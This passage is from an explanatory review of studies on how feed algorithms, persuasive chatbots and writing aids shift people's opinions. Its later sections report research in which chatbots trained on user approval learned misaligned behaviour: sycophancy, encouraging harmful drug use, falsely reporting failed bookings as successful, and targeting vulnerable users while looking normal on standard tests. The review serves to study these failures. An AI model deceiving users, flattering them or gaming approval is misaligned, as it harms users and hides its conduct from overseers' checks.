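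The first survey covered party loyalty and feelings toward the parties, but not the policy issues and news events on which opinions later differed, so the study can't show how far any one person moved on those. Instead, it compares people who changed feeds with people who stayed on their old feed, who are a fair baseline because assignment was random.

### Switching the algorithm on

The table gives results for all four groups as percentages. Random assignment makes the first column comparable with the second, and the third with the fourth.

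| | Stayed on chronological | Moved to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Share Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Do not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
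| Follow any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and gave more conservative answers than people who stayed on the chronological one. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. All five differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are.

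Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indexes and measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Turning on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted an overall index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 in the conservative direction. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

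Party loyalty and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other) did not measurably change. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests in its summary of the study that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts each participant would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts made up 33.0% of the algorithmic feed, only one percentage point more than in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

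Opinions therefore moved toward the side that got the bigger boost, but the extra conservative posts may not be the whole cause. In Democrats' feeds, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, yet Democrats' opinions hardly changed. For Republicans and independents, the share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet they seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to be sure of differences between such groups. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that conservative messages are more persuasive to people who already lean that way. The algorithm also cut news posts by more than half, a larger change than any of these, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that cut from the effect of the extra activists.

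### Switching it off

People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not become measurably more liberal. A lack of data doesn't explain this, since about three times as many participants started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the overall index should have fallen by about 0.12, but it rose by 0.017. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal within seven weeks.

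Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows someone posts by a conservative activist, and the person follows the activist. The activist's posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so the person still sees them after the algorithm is switched off.

To check this, the researchers compared participants' chronological feeds after the experiment, including those of people who were not using that setting. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, posts from conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm. This difference was absent before the experiment, and switching the algorithm off had no significant effect. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, so these figures are less certain than the survey results.

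If the influence comes from the accounts people follow, people who leave a platform should change more than people who only switch off its algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point to an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a month in 2018 became less politically polarized. But Cunningham (2023) found that much of that result came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer significant, so the experiment gives this explanation little support.

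Another possible explanation is that people who have changed their minds keep the new opinion, with or without reminders. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default, for example by wanting more control over what they see. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, and the result did not change, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits.

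The Nature Asia press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, which goes further than the evidence. Persistence is an inference from two different groups of people, because the experiment did not follow anyone from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and back again.

The inference is plausible, though. On the three opinion questions in the table, people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had been on it all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had already influenced the long-standing users and the newcomers had caught up. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa asks what a few years could do if seven weeks can shift opinions. If the newcomers had caught up, most of the effect comes early and further years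 add little. But users had chosen their original feeds, so the resemblance could also be a coincidence.

### No effect on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on feed algorithms came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. Eckles (2023) reports in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* that the change cut time spent on Facebook by 21%. Users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

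A second experiment from the same collaboration, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, had a similar result. The researchers reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

These studies could have detected small changes. Guess and colleagues designed theirs to detect an effect on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the shift in opinions on X. Their results are consistent with the X experiment, because they tested switching an algorithm off, which had no measurable effect on X either. Affective polarization on X stayed the same whether the algorithm was switched on or off. Nobody has tested what happens when Facebook users who have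 never had the algorithm get it for the first time. If someone does, the results may no longer be comparable, because Facebook and Instagram have changed dramatically since 2020, as Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*

Social media's effects on society may also be larger than the small effects measured in an experiment. Cunningham notes that the Meta experiments changed each participant's feed but not those of their friends and family, and measured attitudes after about a month and a half on average. He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments would show. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that ranking algorithms may change what people choose to post, which affects everyone, including the control group.

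Still, a reason an experiment might miss an effect is not evidence that the effect exists. Cunningham himself doubts that social media caused most of the growth in American polarization. That growth began about 20 years before social media, and between 1996 and 2012 it was greatest among the groups least likely to be online.

### Twenty-three minutes of YouTube

The YouTube experiments gave people a new recommender instead of taking an old one away. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, two recommendations took the same side as the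 video they had just watched and two took the other side. For others, three took the same side and one took the other.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. For example, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Their opinions mostly stayed the same. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two significant effects on policy opinions, both in one experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates whose opening video was conservative moved 0.05.

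The experiments also showed that the survey could detect persuasion. The researchers chose moderates' opening videos at random, and those who got a conservative one sometimes ended up more conservative than those who got a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos, and whether the videos grew more extreme made no detectable difference.

Together, the four experiments had 8,883 participants, so they are good evidence against the idea that a slanted recommender radicalises most people in one sitting. But the average session lasted only 23 minutes, and participants could not subscribe to a channel and find it in their feed the next day, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think much of the influence on X works. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of use, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

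### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to change participants' algorithmic feeds on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The extension sent the posts in each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. Participants first used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

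At the end, 1,256 people rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the national trend in affective polarization. They measured these feelings only one day after the experiment, so the changes may not have lasted.

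This small change to the feed affected feelings between the parties, although switching the whole algorithm on or off did not. This may be because Piccardi and colleagues selected posts specifically for their hostility, while switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once. They also moved hostile posts down even if they came from accounts the user followed, which switching to the chronological feed doesn't do. Their results suggest that a feed's influence isn't always hard to reverse, provided the relevant posts disappear from view.

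*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer test, found a similar but modest effect. It tried five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Most of the rankings promoted posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added news from credible sources. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees and reduced a broader index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Six months of these rankings had no larger an effect than a week of Piccardi and colleagues' reranking, although the methods differed too much for a strict comparison.

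### Was the algorithm optimising for the shift?

The X experiment shows that a real feed can shift people's opinions on current issues. Opinions moved toward the content X's algorithm promotes, which is the closest equivalent to moving toward the system's own opinions, since the algorithm has none. The shift was small and affected people's attitudes to news events and how they ranked policy issues. Their deeper values may not have changed. The shift could still affect an agreement score, because such scores usually depend on people's answers to particular questions.

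The experiment does not show that the algorithm was optimising to change people's politics. It clearly favoured popular posts, since posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If conservative activists happened to write posts that attracted more engagement, an algorithm with no political incentive could have promoted them anyway. Elon Musk's preferences as owner could also have played a part, but Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company.

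Settling the matter would require training the same algorithm in a world where recommendations can't change people, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's test requires. Only X has the data and the system to attempt this, but outsiders can at least look for evidence that changing people raises engagement. Switching on the algorithm raised engagement, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the change in opinions contributed. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they added or demoted hostile posts. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the less divisive rankings increased time spent on X by about 20 seconds a day. Making people dislike the other party would therefore not obviously help an algorithm maximise engagement.

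Whether the shift would raise a score depends on how the company calculates it. Suppose X measured how well its feed suits people by the share of recommended posts that come from accounts they follow. Each time a user followed an activist they had found through the feed, this score would rise, even though the feed's recommendations hadn't changed. The score would not rise if X counted only the accounts each person followed on the day they joined.

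### When the first answers come too late

Scoring a system against people's initial preferences works only if someone records those preferences before the system can influence them. On X, 76% of participants were already using the algorithm when the researchers first surveyed them. A company that asked its users today for their initial preferences would have the same problem, because the answers might already reflect years of its recommendations.

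Suppose a person agreed with a feed's typical content on four of ten questions before using it, and on six after a year. If the company first records their answers then, the score starts at six, and the company gets credit for two answers that its feed changed. A penalty for later changes would make this worse by discouraging the system from showing anything that might lead the person back to their original answers.

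The natural fix, switching the algorithm off for a random group of users and using their answers as the baseline, would have failed on X. After seven weeks, the people who had switched it off still gave about the same answers as those who had kept it on, so the company would have concluded that its algorithm had no influence on opinions.

New users would provide a better baseline. A platform could ask people for their opinions when they sign up and keep a random sample of them off the algorithm from the first day. The X participants who started on the chronological feed had to choose it, so many of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before. The effect on someone new to the algorithmic feed could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.12.

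Other platforms may also have influenced new users' opinions before they join, and the sample kept off the algorithm would still read posts by people who use it. The comparison would therefore measure what one platform's algorithm adds from a given date, rather than what people would think in a world without such algorithms. That is enough to judge whether the platform's score has risen because its users changed.

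## Conversations and writing aids that change opinions

X's algorithm influenced people by choosing which of other people's posts to show them. A chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer objections. It can also take a side, which makes it easier to tell whether people have moved toward that side than it is with a feed. In most of these experiments, researchers pick the side, instruct a language model to argue for it, and have people rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effects below are in points on that scale.

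### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then received each person's reasons and tried to talk them out of the belief in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

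Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect was smaller among people who called the theory very important to their worldview, but their belief still fell by about 6 points. Two months after the first experiment, belief had not measurably recovered.

In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The point estimates above come from the original version. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still show a fall in belief of about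 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Follow-up studies suggest that the arguments matter more than who delivers them. *Just the facts* varied features of the conversation across eight groups, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. It also persisted when researchers presented the AI as a human expert (*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*). In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment in which the method reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and made participants who had disliked Jews view them more favourably.

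### Voters, debaters and fundraisers

Opinions about famous politicians moved much less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Preferences moved 2 to 3 points toward the model's candidate. The largest shift that Bailey and Torres (2025) mention in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* is 3.9 points, among likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

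Opinions on policy are easier to change, and researchers have compared how well AI and skilled people change them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the British public discuss ten policies by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

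| Persuader | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The improvement from 8.3 to 9.7 could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the various groups of human persuaders.

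It was hard to tell from the film ratings whether people's preferences had changed or only the numbers they gave. A test with real money gives some evidence. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. So people changed what they did as well as what they said, although about four and a half months later neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

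### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of these effects in an earlier set of experiments. It analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

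The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions:

| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several possible replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to copy successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
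| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This difference increased persuasiveness more than the researchers expected a hundredfold increase in computing power to. Tailoring messages to each person added little, even though some models knew the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. That counts against the popular fear that a machine will persuade people by exploiting their individual weaknesses.

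Most of the successful changes made the model produce more claims that someone could check. An instruction to use facts and evidence worked better than "Be as persuasive as you can", while instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw them out about their own experiences, did worse. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

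Those figures are correlations, but the 2026 contest with human persuaders included a more direct test, in which Hackenburg and colleagues made one AI reply as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the restriction, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also changed the speed and length of the replies, so the test doesn't prove that the claims were responsible. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

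### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. Claims were less accurate under the most persuasive settings. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower for the newer version than for the older one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model optimized for persuasion in every setting would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

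The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training open models to copy successful conversations made their claims more accurate without measurably changing how persuasive they were. Perhaps the falsehoods appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a conversation runs out of accurate ones.

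In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A developer who relied on user complaints to find a misleading model would probably miss it.

### Correcting a belief and planting one

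The technique that reduces belief in conspiracy theories can also increase it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against it. The study had no separate control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic.

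Belief in the conspiracy theory started at about 55 points. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these two effects is small enough to be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, it argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, and the effects were similar.

Suppose a developer defines agreement as 100 minus the distance between the person's rating and the position the model defends. A model that treats the theory as false defends a position of 0, and the conversation raises agreement from 45 to about 57. A model that treats it as true defends a position of 100, and agreement rises from 55 to about 69. The score improves by nearly the same amount in both conversations, although fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

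User feedback would not have exposed the problem either. When the model promoted the conspiracy, people rated its arguments as stronger and the model as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. But shifts of 40 points or more were over twice as common when the model argued against the theory (16% of people, compared with 7%). And when a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

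The researchers also told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracies, the share of its claims that were false dropped from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6. But its effect when arguing against conspiracies hardly changed, at 11.0 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

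The instruction may not work as well on other topics. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that the models in the election study spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides, even when explicitly told to be truthful. Truthfulness also can't settle a disagreement about values. A model could argue for higher or lower taxes using only accurate facts, and the person would move toward whichever side the developer had picked.

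Scoring the model against the person's first answers worked for the shopping app, but here it removes the credit for correcting a false belief as well as the credit for planting one. A model that told people their conspiracy theories were right would score well. For factual questions, a developer can use an independent answer key instead, as in the experiment on medical diagnosis. Questions about which policy someone prefers have no such key, so the person's earlier answers are still useful.

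### How much of the change lasts

The experiments disagree about how quickly the effects fade:

| Study | Topic | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Presidential candidates | Over a month | About a third |
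| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

One possible reason for the difference is that people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and presidents, while someone who learns that a supposed piece of evidence for a conspiracy was false may never hear anything that revives their belief. The studies also used different models and kinds of participants, so this is a guess.

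The last row has the longest follow-up. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points several months later, by which time the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Even a small lasting effect makes it unlikely that people only told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

An agreement score therefore depends heavily on when people are surveyed. A company that asks for people's opinions at the end of each chat would record the full 12.9-point change, even if most of it is gone by the following year. If people came back to the same topic every week, they might have little time to return to their earlier opinions. These experiments can't show whether the effects of many conversations would add up, level off or make people tired of the subject, because none of them followed people through months of regular use.

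### Writing aids

Unlike a chatbot that openly argues for a policy, a writing assistant can influence people without making an argument to them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations of their text favouring one side.

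Independent judges found that people who used the assistant wrote posts that leaned toward its side. Some of this slant also appeared in the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, without the assistant. The survey matters because people may have accepted suggestions they didn't quite believe, for example to finish sooner, so the posts alone couldn't show that their opinions had changed.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which tested more than 2,500 people on topics such as the death penalty. Participants' opinions again moved toward the position in the assistant's suggestions, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote had more effect than similar text that people only read, so the effect doesn't come only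 from seeing one side's points. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

Suspicion does seem to protect people against an open argument. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. Perhaps people can discount an argument from a biased source more easily than words they have just put in their own post with a writing aid.

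Developers could measure a writing aid by how often users keep its suggestions. Like other agreement scores, this one would rise whether the assistant learned the user's views or the user adopted the assistant's. Asking users for their opinions first would help distinguish these cases, but this is harder to do with a writing aid because people who open a word processor to write a letter don't expect to be surveyed.

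### Outside a paid survey

There are good reasons to expect smaller effects in ordinary life. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and in the 2026 study the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most voters are unlikely to spend that long debating rail policy with a chatbot. In the peer review file for the election study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a reviewer of an early version wrote that people who choose to talk with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that a real campaign has more distractions and more cynicism. The same reviewer doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points would have much influence on an election with many competing messages.

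Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept these limits. They note that messages usually differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness, so a mediocre advertisement that millions see can matter more than a very persuasive conversation that few people have. Rival campaigns could also both use AI, and their efforts might partly cancel out.

Some of these points apply less to an assistant that people already use. Participants in the 2025 experiments would have received their fixed fee after two exchanges, but they continued for seven on average, so payment alone doesn't explain their attention. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and no campaign has to attract them. If one company's assistant leans the same way in all those conversations, there may be no rival assistant arguing the other side. The lean would probably be much weaker than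 in the experiments, though, because an ordinary assistant has no instruction to persuade anyone.

### The models had instructions to persuade

The experiments suggest that the answer to three of the four questions is yes. Language models can change people's opinions, those opinions move toward the model's side, and a score based on people's latest answers would rise. But the researchers told the models which side to argue for and set up the writing assistants to be biased, so the results don't show that a model would start persuading people because training rewarded agreement.

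One part of the 2025 study comes closer to that. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict how good an outcome will be. Theirs predicted how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

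The researchers deliberately made belief change the target, but a developer could set nearly the same target without meaning to. Suppose a model always defends the same position on a policy, and the developer picks replies by how closely the person agrees with the model at the end of the chat. If the person starts at 40 on a scale where the model's position is 100, the reply that produces the highest final agreement is also the one that changes the person's mind the most, so the developer would be selecting for persuasion. In the experiment, this kind of selection also had the unintended effect of making open models' claims slightly less accurate.

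The equivalence holds only while the model's position is fixed, since a model that can change its answer could simply agree with the person.

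## Chatbots trained on user approval

Many chatbots can change their answers to suit the user, and developers train them partly on whether users liked those answers. A thumbs-up records that a reply matched the user's idea of a good reply, so the share of replies that get one is an agreement score, and companies already optimise it.

A chatbot can raise this score through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when the facts or the situation call for something else. This differs from a preference shift, in which the user's preferences change to fit the system. Both can happen in one conversation, but evidence of sycophancy alone doesn't show that anyone's preferences have changed.

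### From a heart to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart symbols that users can leave on its messages.

1. They collected a million replies, along with the conversation before each one and a record of whether the user had left a heart. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in this dataset.
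2. They trained a reward model on the data to predict how likely a reply is to get a heart.
3. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the best one. Separate reward models did the same for helpfulness and safety.

Meta then tried three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

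| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart as they finish a chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing.

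Apart from such tricks, approval can rise in three ways. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a business plan. The chatbot could get a thumbs-up by finding a mistake in the budget. If the user already thinks the plan is brilliant, it could get a thumbs-up by agreeing. Or months of praise could change what the user wants from feedback, so that they give a thumbs-up to praise they wouldn't have approved of at first. The company counts one more thumbs-up in each case. Like the viewers who gave star ratings after seeing a prediction, the user judges the system after it has had a chance to influence their judgement.

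As with the conspiracy theories, scoring the chatbot against the user's first opinion would still reward it for praising the plan.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from approval when some users approve of the wrong things. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

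The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, and the researchers labelled conversations with especially good ratings as thumbs-up and those with especially bad ratings as thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a training method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

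| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their own view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
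| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |

In the drug and politics examples, the chatbot moved toward the user's position. In the smoking example, an undecided user changed position, and the chatbot benefited from that user's good mood afterwards. When the chatbot couldn't provide a booking, some of its replies asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. These replies encouraged the user to stop wanting something unavailable, as the fox in Elster's fable does on its own when it decides the grapes are sour.

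In these tests every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking help with a drug problem. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the drug-problem test with a population in which most users preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the other 98%. It identified the 2% from their background information, which in the main version hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the hints were less direct.

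A company that looked at average behaviour would hardly notice the targeting. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target the 2%.

One safeguard, adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests. Another safeguard used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking case, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to avoid bad ratings by discouraging users from booking. The filter was least able to recognise this tactic, which changed what users wanted.

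The same kinds of behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times as large. But the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real users would reward the same things. The researchers also trained the models to look only one or two exchanges ahead, because attempts with up to ten were unstable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a chatbot that could plan to change someone over months.

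### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, although users had approved of the update in testing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to restore the previous version three days later.

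OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably amplified the problem because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and gave no results for the same update without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

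Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

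Over the following weekend, OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, and concluded that something was wrong. Approval can therefore help warn of a problem, but a brief trial can miss problems that appear in wider use. The account is evidence that a company can train and select a sycophantic model partly by approval. It does not address whether users' own preferences changed.

### Other sources of sycophancy

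Approval may be a smaller cause of sycophancy than this episode suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to copy example answers, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

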